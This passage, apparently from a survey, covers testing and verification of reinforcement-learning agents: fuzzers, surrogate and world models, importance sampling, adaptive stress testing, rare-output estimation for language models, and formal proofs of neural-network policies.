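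Lin and colleagues therefore designed Prior Random Testing, which ignores rewards and relies on the tester's knowledge of the task. For each value in the configuration, the tester chooses the setting that should make the task hardest. In Cart Pole, this means starting with the cart and pole at the edges of their permitted ranges. In Lunar Lander, it means the strongest initial push. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is near the bottom of the valley with no speed, which is the middle of the ranges for position and speed.

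The program then places each new test far from the earlier ones. Suppose a configuration has one value between 0 and 1, and earlier tests have used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The program first tries a value at or near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and then one near 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest. When a configuration has several values, the program sets them one at a time. For each value after the first, it considers only earlier tests that were similar in the values already set.

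This procedure tends to try the edges early, which is what the tester wants in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. For Mountain Car, the program moves the edges to the middle. On the same scale from 0 to 1, a value t in the lower half becomes 0.5 − t and one in the upper half becomes 1.5 − t, so both 0 and 1 become 0.5. The tests remain evenly spread.

Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. The table shows the average over 20 repetitions.

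| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests in three of the four tasks, although its advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search in Humanoid was not statistically significant. In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, less than a quarter as many as Prior Random Testing. This comparison is biased towards MDPFuzz, which started with 2,000 configurations that the agent was known to pass. The 96 tests don't include the runs needed to establish that.

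Random testing also beat MDPFuzz in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This seems to contradict the results of Kang and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things and used different versions of MDPFuzz. A fuzzer that stays close to its first crash and produces hundreds of similar ones will do well over 12 hours, but staying close doesn't help it find the first crash sooner.

The human guess about where an agent will fail doesn't have to be exact. The failures in Mountain Car lay to one side of the predicted spot, but the method still needed only a fifth as many tests as random testing. Lin and colleagues then trained agents for three of the tasks with eight different algorithms. Agents for the same task tended to fail in the same blocks of configurations, roughly where the difficulty of the task suggested. They also had isolated failures elsewhere, which prior knowledge doesn't help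 find. The method can find these only because its tests are evenly spread.

In two of these tasks, and in Humanoid, the difficulty of the hardest test depends on the range the tester chooses. Widening the range of initial pushes in Lunar Lander makes the edges of that range more dangerous, which favours a method that tries the edges first. Lin and colleagues suggest similar rules for larger environments, such as more vehicles in CARLA and bigger obstacles in BipedalWalker, but did not test either.

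### Predicting the result without running the test

When each run is slow, a surrogate model can save time by predicting the outcome, so that the developer runs only the configurations most likely to make the agent fail. Biagiola and Tonella's tool INDAGO trains a small neural network on the log of the agent's own training, which contains thousands of episodes, each with a configuration and a result. The network learns to estimate the probability of failure from the configuration alone.

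INDAGO then searches for configurations with a high estimate. It can start from recorded failures and change the values that most affect the network's output, or it can use a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines the best configurations over many generations. Neither search needs the simulator, which the tester uses only at the end to check whether the agent really fails.

The log also records what happened at every step, but INDAGO doesn't use these records. *DreamTest* (Xu and colleagues, October 2026) uses them to train a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. Given a configuration, the model predicts the agent's first action, the situation that follows, the next action, and so on until the episode ends. Xu and colleagues call this sequence an imagined episode.

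At each step t of imagined episode k, the model gives two further numbers. One is the probability d̂ that the episode ends at this step if it has lasted this long. The other, ŷ, estimates how likely the episode is to count as a failure if it ends here. The score of configuration c is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}, \qquad S_{k,t} = \prod_{u \le t}\bigl(1-\hat d_{k,u}\bigr)$$

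Here S is the probability that the episode is still running, which starts at 1, and K is the number of imagined episodes. For example, take one episode of three steps:

| Step | Chance of ending now (d̂) | Failure estimate (ŷ) | Chance of reaching and ending at this step | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.36 |
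| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 | 0.18 |

The score is 0.56. The weighting keeps a high failure estimate from dominating the score when the episode is unlikely to end. DreamTest averages over several imagined episodes because the model is partly random.

Xu and colleagues compared it with earlier surrogates on a parking car, a humanoid that has to stay upright, and DonkeyCar, a small simulated car that steers by camera. They used each method to choose 50 configurations and ran them all in the simulator. They counted a failure as novel if its configuration didn't match that of any failure in the training log. The table shows the best combination of surrogate and search for each task, with predictions averaged over groups of ten models.

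| Task | DreamTest: novel failures | Best other surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% (not significant, p = 0.10) |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

Random testing and MDPFuzz each found fewer than one novel failure in 50 runs on Parking and DonkeyCar. The test was unfair to MDPFuzz, which learns from the results of its runs and had only 50, while the surrogates had already learned from between 5,000 and 12,000 training episodes. But developers usually have a log of training episodes anyway, so using it takes no extra simulator time.

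Simulating the episode helped most in DonkeyCar. When Xu and colleagues used the same trained network to classify configurations directly, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.393 to 0.177. This score equals the failure rate if configurations are ranked at random and 1 if every failure is ranked first. The score for Humanoid hardly changed. A likely reason is that the humanoid's initial posture largely decides whether it falls, while the car's chance of leaving the road depends on how it takes each bend.

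The world model imitates the agent's decisions instead of running its policy. Its errors build up over an episode, and in DonkeyCar an imagined car sometimes keeps driving after the real one would have crashed. The scores are therefore useful for deciding what to run first, but they aren't reliable probabilities of failure.

DreamTest also requires training models in advance. Each model took about 20 minutes to train for Parking and Humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, and the best results needed ten models. Ranking 3,000 configurations then took about 30 seconds. For a simulator as fast as MountainCar, running the tests directly would be simpler.

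### When the training log is out of date

An agent keeps learning after an episode is logged, so some recorded failures are out of date. About 60% of the recorded failures that Xu and colleagues reran with the finished agent ended in a pass. Parking's overall failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4% on rerunning, which understates how many recorded failures were out of date.

A surrogate trained on the old labels will direct some of the search to starting conditions under which the agent no longer fails. Searches that begin from recorded failures have the same problem. Earlier evaluations of surrogates also used the old labels as the correct answers, so they partly measured how well a surrogate predicted the behaviour of an agent that was still being trained.

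The error can go in either direction. Rerunning the DonkeyCar episodes turned 227 failures into passes and 291 passes into failures, raising the failure rate from 11.5% to 12.8%. Some of these changes may come from randomness in the simulator. A developer can reduce the error by rerunning the recorded failures before starting a search, which would take only 132 episodes in Parking. Finding the passes that have become failures is harder because it means rerunning most of the log.

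### Does a larger number of crashes make a better test?

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the seed or the path of the episode differs, so a car that hits the same wall twice, a few centimetres apart, can add two crashes to the total. They point out that similar collisions can have different causes, such as a misjudgement in one case and a slow reaction in the other, but their rule counts the crashes separately even when the cause is the same.

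To see how much the crashes differed, they also sorted them into clusters by the path the agent took. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into an average of 2.0 clusters, while random testing's 157 crashes fell into 6.2. G-Model covered 10.4 clusters with 188 crashes, and SeqDivFuzz, which found the fewest crashes, covered 8.4. MDPFuzz appears to have found a weakness that produced many crashes and then kept searching near it.

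The order was different in BipedalWalker. Quality-diversity search covered 16.4 clusters, random testing 15.8 and MDPFuzz 13.0, while the other three methods covered 2.0 each. SeqDivFuzz started the robot on the most varied terrain, with 8.0 clusters of starting conditions compared with 2.0 for every other method, but the robot still fell in only two ways.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends INDAGO with a second goal. The resulting tool, INDAGO-Nexus, looks for configurations that are likely to make the agent fail and that also differ from those it has already selected. These goals can conflict, so the search keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. It then usually picks the one at the "knee" of this set, where a small gain on one goal would mean a large loss on the other.

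In a typical run on the parking task, INDAGO found 14.5 failures in 5 clusters, while the new tool, INDAGO-Nexus, found 10 failures in 7 clusters. A developer would learn more from the 10 failures because they cover more clusters. INDAGO-Nexus also covered more clusters in the self-driving task (5.5, against 3 for INDAGO). In Humanoid, both tools found only one cluster.

In Parking, always choosing the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure did not maximise the number of real failures. It found 7, in 3 or 4 clusters. The surrogate's highest scores were apparently not its most reliable, and spreading the tests out gave some protection against its mistakes.

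Counting clusters also has problems, because the number depends on how finely the method divides the crashes and which measurements it uses. Bartlett and colleagues recorded only the humanoid's vertical movement, so falls to the left and right could look the same. Kang and colleagues examined examples from two BipedalWalker clusters and found forward falls in one and backward falls in the other, which is encouraging but only a small check. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison for every number of clusters from 2 to 40 rather than choosing one, and DreamTest covered the most clusters in most settings.

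They also found that a search can inflate its failure count by repeating old failures. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of these were exact copies of failures in the training log. The roughly 4 novel failures covered 1.1 clusters on average, while ranking a fresh set of random configurations gave 12 novel failures in 4.8 clusters. A configuration counted as novel even if only one of its values differed, in the fourth decimal place.

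A developer needs to see what kinds of failure a search found as well as how many. Adding a second search method may reveal more than running the first for longer, since Kang and colleagues found that different fuzzers produced crashes from seeds that hardly overlapped.

### Retraining on the crashes

Kang and colleagues used BipedalWalker to test whether training an agent on its failures makes it more reliable. For each fuzzer, they mixed 10,000 steps from the crashes it had found with 90,000 steps from the agent's normal training, and gave each crash step ten times the weight of a normal one. They trained the agent further on this mixture, then ran the same fuzzer for another 12 hours.

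After retraining, the quality-diversity method found 42% fewer crashes, down from 2,418 to 1,414, the largest improvement. MDPFuzz found 20% fewer and random testing 8% fewer. CureFuzz found 804 crashes both before and after retraining, whereas He and colleagues reported 73% fewer faults after repair in the original CureFuzz paper.

The unchanged total may reflect how CureFuzz works more than how well the repair worked. Kang and colleagues also ran CureFuzz on the agents they had retrained with the other methods' crashes, and it found 785 to 802 crashes in each. Other fuzzers found large differences between the same agents. If CureFuzz stops using a seed after its first crash, its total has an upper limit, and an agent would have to become much safer before the total fell.

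The results were less favourable when each retrained agent was tested with the other fuzzers. Random testing found 48% more crashes in the agent retrained on CureFuzz's crashes than it had before retraining, and MDPFuzz found 31% more in the agent retrained on the quality-diversity crashes. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes improved the agent under all six methods, by 2% to 80%. SeqDivFuzz had found fewer than 100 crashes, so a useful repair does not require a large collection.

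Kang and colleagues also ran the retrained agents on 1,000 random configurations they had set aside. The original agent failed 16 of these. After retraining on the quality-diversity crashes, it failed 19, even though the fuzzer's own results had improved by 42%. It failed 13 after retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes and 26 after retraining on those from random testing. Differences of three failures could easily be chance, but none of these results suggests a large improvement in ordinary use.

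The totals also don't show how much the agent changed. The quality-diversity repair fixed 12 of the 16 original failures, but the retrained agent also failed in 15 configurations that the original agent had passed, which brought the total to 19. A developer who reran only the old failures would have seen the 12 fixes and missed the 15 new failures. To notice new failures, developers have to rerun configurations that the agent used to pass, and keep those configurations out of the retraining data.

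## How often does an agent fail, and how many runs does it take to know?

The fuzzer MDPFuzz made the car in the CARLA traffic simulator crash in about 15% of its tests, compared with 6.6% of random tests. The fuzzer looked for configurations likely to cause a crash, so the 15% is not the car's failure rate. The 6.6% applies only to traffic that resembles the random configurations. To measure how often an agent will fail in use, a tester has to draw each configuration as often as it occurs in use, or correct for the difference.

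Uesato and colleagues write the failure rate as

$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)]$$

Here X is a starting configuration drawn from the conditions of use, Z is all the randomness the tester can't control, and c is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't.

### When no run fails

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record over n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

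$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For n = 3,000 this gives about 0.1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would complete 3,000 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time, so the tester can report 0.1% as a 95% upper bound. The tester can't tell from these runs whether the true rate is zero or, say, 0.09%.

The runs have to be independent. If the policy and simulator are both deterministic, 3,000 runs from 30 starting positions amount to only 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 10%. A developer who repairs the agent after finding a failure has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

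Uesato and colleagues describe a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They conclude that the company would need to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident in the car. By the formula above, 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a crash. A car that averages one crash per 100 million miles still has a 37% chance of completing the first 100 million without one.

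### Measuring a rate

An upper bound may be enough to approve an agent, but comparing two agents or predicting the number of accidents requires an estimate of the rate itself. With N random runs, the estimate is the number of failures divided by N. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs needed for a relative standard error of ε:

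$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10%, N is about a million. A million runs produce about 100 failures, and that count typically varies by about 10 from one set of runs to the next. At 20 seconds per run, the test takes about 230 days on one computer, or a little over two days on a hundred. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the formula gives 100 billion runs, which would take one computer more than 60,000 years.

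Showing only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, or about a week. An agent whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing, so an agent has to be considerably better than the limit to pass reliably.

### Sampling failures more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing difficult configurations more often than they occur, and then reweighting the results. Let P(x) be the probability of configuration x in use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails from x. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

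$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The second sum is an average over configurations drawn from Q, so the tester can estimate it from n test runs:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The distribution Q is called the proposal, and w is the importance weight. A configuration that is ten times as common in the test as in use has a weight of 0.1, so a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure.

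Take a parking car that starts from an awkward position in 1% of cases. The tester makes half of the starts awkward.

| Start | Share in use | Crash rate | Share in test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward | 1% | 5% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% | 50% | 1.98 |

The true crash rate is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 6 in 10,000. A thousand random runs would have a 55% chance of no crashes. A thousand runs from the tester's proposal should contain about 25 crashes, all or nearly all from awkward starts. The raw crash rate is 2.5%, but the weighted estimate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 5 in 10,000.

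This estimate is slightly too low because the test usually contains no crash from an ordinary start. About one test in twenty contains such a crash, which adds 1.98 / 1,000 to the estimate and raises it to about 25 in 10,000, four times the true rate. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but a single test can be misleading. If the tester uses only awkward starts, Q is zero for ordinary starts and the estimate stays near 5 in 10,000 however many runs the tester adds.

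Uesato and colleagues prove that the most accurate proposal makes Q(x) proportional to P(x) times the square root of f(x). In the parking example, only 18% of the starts would then be awkward. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% would take about 41,000 runs, compared with 57,000 for the half-and-half test and 167,000 for random testing. However, a tester doesn't know f(x) beforehand.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

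In 2018, five years before the surrogate-based tool INDAGO, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate f(x). The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures of earlier versions recorded during training. The network learned to predict whether an episode would end in failure from the starting configuration, how far training had progressed and, where it applied, how much random exploration the agent had used.

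The predictions don't have to be accurate in absolute terms. If the network overestimates every failure probability by a factor of ten, the ranking of configurations stays the same and the weights cancel the error. However, the method assumes that the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as its weaker predecessors.

To find a failure, they drew thousands of random configurations, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew random configurations and accepted each with a probability based on its predicted chance of failure, which produces the proposal Q. They then ran the agent from the accepted configurations and weighted the failures.

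They tested both methods on a car in the TORCS racing simulator and on the simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The first two columns give the average number of episodes to the first failure for the median of five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

| Task | First failure: random | First failure: predictor | Rate: random | Rate: predictor |
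|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure of the humanoid became about 3,100 times more efficient. Measuring its failure rate became only 34 times more efficient, because an estimate has to include every common way of failing, while a search can stop at the first weakness it finds. The average time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to about an hour and a quarter, including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

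Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Random tests had found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The latest version was not the most reliable, so further training had not steadily reduced the failure rate.

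If a predictor gives a dangerous configuration too low a score, the estimate will usually be too low, just as it is when the proposal in the parking example has too few ordinary starts. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when failures are so rare that random testing finds none.

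### Disturbances during an episode

A car can start from an easy position and still crash because a pedestrian steps out or a sensor gives a wrong reading several seconds later. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of such events that ends in failure. If aₜ is the disturbance at step t and E is the set of failed states, it looks for the sequence that satisfies

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the episode ends in } E$$

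The search is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop:

1. A program called the solver chooses a disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed.
2. The simulator applies it and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward and learns to choose better disturbances.

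The solver's reward at each step is usually the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the episode ends without a failure, the solver also receives a penalty based on how far it was from causing one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) calls how far the solver was from a failure the miss distance. For a car and a pedestrian, it can be the distance between them.

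Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that, without the penalty, the solver may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause a failure. They used an algorithm that returns to states it has already reached and explores from there. It found collisions without information about the distance to the pedestrian, in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods failed.

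*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The search found several types of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS, and the results helped support certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to road traffic. A deep reinforcement learning solver found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it used less computation.

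The most likely failure shows how little has to go wrong, but its probability can be far lower than the overall failure rate. If the most likely crash has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other crash sequences each have a probability of one in ten million, the total crash rate is about one in a thousand. Almost all of that comes from sequences that the search didn't report.

### Training an opponent to measure the rate

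Corso and colleagues describe the general setting as an adversarial Markov decision process. The states are the same as in the original task, but the learner is an opponent whose actions are the disturbances. The policy under test becomes part of the environment, and the reward measures how close the episode came to failure. An opponent trained only to cause as many failures as possible produces a list of failures. If the tester knows how likely each disturbance is in normal use, importance sampling can use those failures to estimate the failure rate.

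The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t)}{Q(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Long episodes make this product unstable. If the opponent makes each disturbance in a sequence 20% less likely than in normal use, each step has a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Over 50 steps the weights multiply to 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000, so a single crash can dominate the estimate.

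Corso and colleagues tested their estimation method on a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps against random pushes. The controller followed fixed rules rather than a learned policy. With pushes of any size, the pendulum fell in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. They gave each method 50,000 runs, in which random testing should produce about one fall, and repeated the experiment ten times.

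| Method | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 103% | +43% |
| One opponent | 51% | −51% |
| Two opponents | 10% | −4% |
| Four opponents | 14% | +2% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. A single opponent usually learned to push it only one way, so it missed the failures in the other direction and reported about half the true rate. The errors in its ten estimates had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so getting the same answer by repeating a method is poor evidence that the answer is right. Two opponents could each specialise in one direction, but someone testing a more complex agent won't know how many directions there are. The method also failed in early trials with many disturbances at each step.

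### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested an automated car by training the vehicles around it. These vehicles drive like the human drivers in recorded traffic most of the time, but at selected moments they make a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability.

Most moments in traffic carry no risk, and the opponent learns nothing from them. Feng and colleagues therefore removed these moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of all steps. An opponent trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

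On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated tests, about 20,000 times its crash rate in normal simulated traffic (1.58 in 10 million). After weighting, the accelerated rate matched the normal rate within the precision of the experiment. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 accelerated tests instead of 190 million normal ones, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated roundabout, the number of tests needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

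These figures count tests and leave out the computation for training the other vehicles. The normal simulation produced only about 37 crashes in 234 million episodes, too few to detect a small error in the weighted rate. For comparison, Feng and colleagues also trained an opponent that learned only from its own current behaviour. It caused increasingly many crashes during training, but tests with it underestimated the crash rate. The method estimates the crash rate in the simulation's traffic model, which may not match the rate on real roads.

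Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained an opponent for a different purpose, falsification, which means searching for any run that violates a stated requirement. The opponent drives in front of other cars and tries to make them crash while staying safe itself. The cars under test used rule-based cruise control, with lane changes in one of the two scenarios.

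In 1,000 samples on a multi-lane highway, the trained opponent caused about 155 crashes, compared with 118 for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts its sampling towards the most successful attacks. In a single-lane queue of cars, the trained opponent caused 104 crashes and the cross-entropy method caused 528. The trained opponent also took two to three times as long per simulation, so the cross-entropy method found more crashes per hour in both scenarios. Chang and colleagues didn't weight the crashes by how often human drivers behave in the ways that caused them, so these results can't be used to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

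### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually chooses each token, a word or part of a word, at random according to its probability. The same request can therefore produce a harmless answer millions of times and a harmful one once. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces a rare output for a fixed request.

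Their proposal is a copy of the model with altered weights. They train the copy to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. They then sample texts from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For N samples, the variance relative to the square of the true rate is

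$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here r is the share of the copy's texts that contain the event, and χ² measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of the texts that contain it. Training can increase r by making the copy repeat one easy route to the event, but this also increases χ² and makes the estimate unstable.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events they tested were appearances of a particular token, because they could calculate the true rate of such events by another method. On GPT-2 Small, with 50-token texts and event probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Random sampling needed about 92 million. Including the training of the copy, the method was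 about 950 times more efficient than random sampling.

For more common events, training the copy uses more compute than it saves. For three given words in a given order, which had a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much compute as random sampling. It also needs access to the model's weights and a signal that guides the copy towards the event. A token's probability is an easy signal to use, but a developer estimating how often an agent deletes the wrong database has to find a comparable signal. Yang and colleagues did not test agents that use tools.

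### Variation between training runs

The methods above measure the failure rate of one finished policy. A researcher judging a training algorithm also has to allow for differences between the policies it produces. Failure rates among the five humanoid agents of Uesato and colleagues ranged from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 180,000.

If a researcher trains m policies and runs each for n episodes, the variance of the average result is

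$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{policies}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}}}{m\,n}$$

The first term comes from differences between policies and the second from chance within each policy's episodes. Running more episodes reduces only the second term.

Suppose eight policies fail 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 53 times in 1,000 episodes each. Pooling the 8,000 episodes gives a failure rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. None of the eight policies has an observed rate in that range. The interval is too narrow to describe the algorithm because it is calculated as if all 8,000 episodes were independent, when they come from only eight independent training runs.

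The interquartile mean reduces the influence of unusual runs. The researcher sorts the results, removes the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Here the remaining results are 3, 4, 4 and 5 failures per 1,000, so the interquartile mean is 4, compared with 10 for the ordinary mean. The interquartile mean describes a typical policy better, but it leaves out the policy that failed 53 times. When assessing safety, the researcher should also report the worst result.

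The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval for the interquartile mean. The researcher draws eight results at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the new set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form the interval. In this example it runs from about 3 to 17 failures per 1,000, because some of the new sets contain the bad policy three times or more.

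The bootstrap can't represent a kind of policy that no training run produced. If all five training runs produce an acceptable policy, the formula for records with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the share of training runs that would produce an unacceptable one.

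## Can a policy be proved safe?

After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester still can't rule out a failure rate just under 0.1%. Formal verification aims to rule out failures altogether by proving mathematically that a policy has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Tools called provers search for these proofs.

In their survey of such proofs, Marzari and colleagues separate properties of a single decision from properties of a whole episode. Their example is a robot that navigates by laser distance readings and can go forward, left or right. Proving the single-decision property "Never choose forward when an obstacle is directly ahead" requires only the network and the range of readings that such an obstacle could produce. "Never reach a collision" is a property of the whole episode, so proving it also requires a model of how the robot moves. The first property doesn't imply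 the second, because a robot that always turns left at an obstacle can still hit a wall on its left.

### Searching for a bad decision

A one-decision problem consists of a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if

$$\exists x \in X:\ f(x) \in Y$$

Take a car that receives a single number x, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3 whenever there is an obstacle ahead. Its network scores two actions, and the car takes the one with the higher score:

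$$\text{forward} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.1), \qquad \text{brake} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 0.1)$$

ReLU, a standard part of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. An output is unsafe if the forward score equals or exceeds the brake score.

Constraint solving treats the search for an unsafe input as an algebra problem. Each ReLU is either active, when it passes its input through, or inactive, when it outputs 0. Once the prover has chosen one of these for every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods can solve. The car's network has two ReLUs and so four cases:

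- If both ReLUs are active, an unsafe input needs 2x − 0.1 ≥ 2x + 0.1, which is impossible.
- In the two cases where the forward ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0.05, which is outside the range.
- In the remaining case, the brake ReLU is inactive and x is at most −0.05, which is also outside the range.

The car therefore brakes for every x between 0.1 and 0.3. If one of the cases had a solution, the prover would return that value of x, and the tester could run the policy on it to see the mistake.

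A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The method in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of them. Its prover starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules and corrects them one by one. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. After the prover had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds it had calculated often left only one possible case for each of the others. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

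### Bounding all the outputs at once

Bound propagation takes a range of inputs to the policy network and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. If this output range contains no unsafe outputs, the policy is safe for all those inputs. If it contains only unsafe outputs, the policy is unsafe for all of them. If it contains both, the method cannot determine whether the policy is safe, because the network may never produce the unsafe outputs in the range.

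For the car, the forward score lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the brake score between 0.3 and 0.7. The brake score is always 0.2 higher, because both scores rise together. But a prover that treats the ranges separately can conclude only that the brake score minus the forward score lies between 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it can't determine which score is higher. The value −0.2 combines the brake score at x = 0.1 with the forward score at x = 0.3, but x can't have both values at once.

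Branch and bound divides the problem into smaller parts and bounds each one. Splitting the car's input range into four equal parts is enough:

| x | Forward score | Brake score | Lead of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

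Two parts would give a lead of between 0 and 0.4, which doesn't exclude a tie.

Splitting every input into four parts gives 1,024 combinations for a network with five inputs and about a trillion for one with 20. Provers therefore split only where it seems to help, and they also use tighter bounds. For example, a prover can keep each score as a formula in x. Both of the car's ReLUs are active over the whole range, so it can subtract one formula from the other and get a lead of exactly 0.2 without splitting anything. If the input z of a ReLU can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, the prover encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

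$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

It can then adjust α to make the final bound as tight as possible.

### Aircraft collision avoidance, 2017 and 2026

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested 45 prototype networks for it, which together replace a 2 GB table of scores with less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs, receives the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks did not learn from reward, but they choose actions from observations, so the same methods apply to them as to a trained policy.

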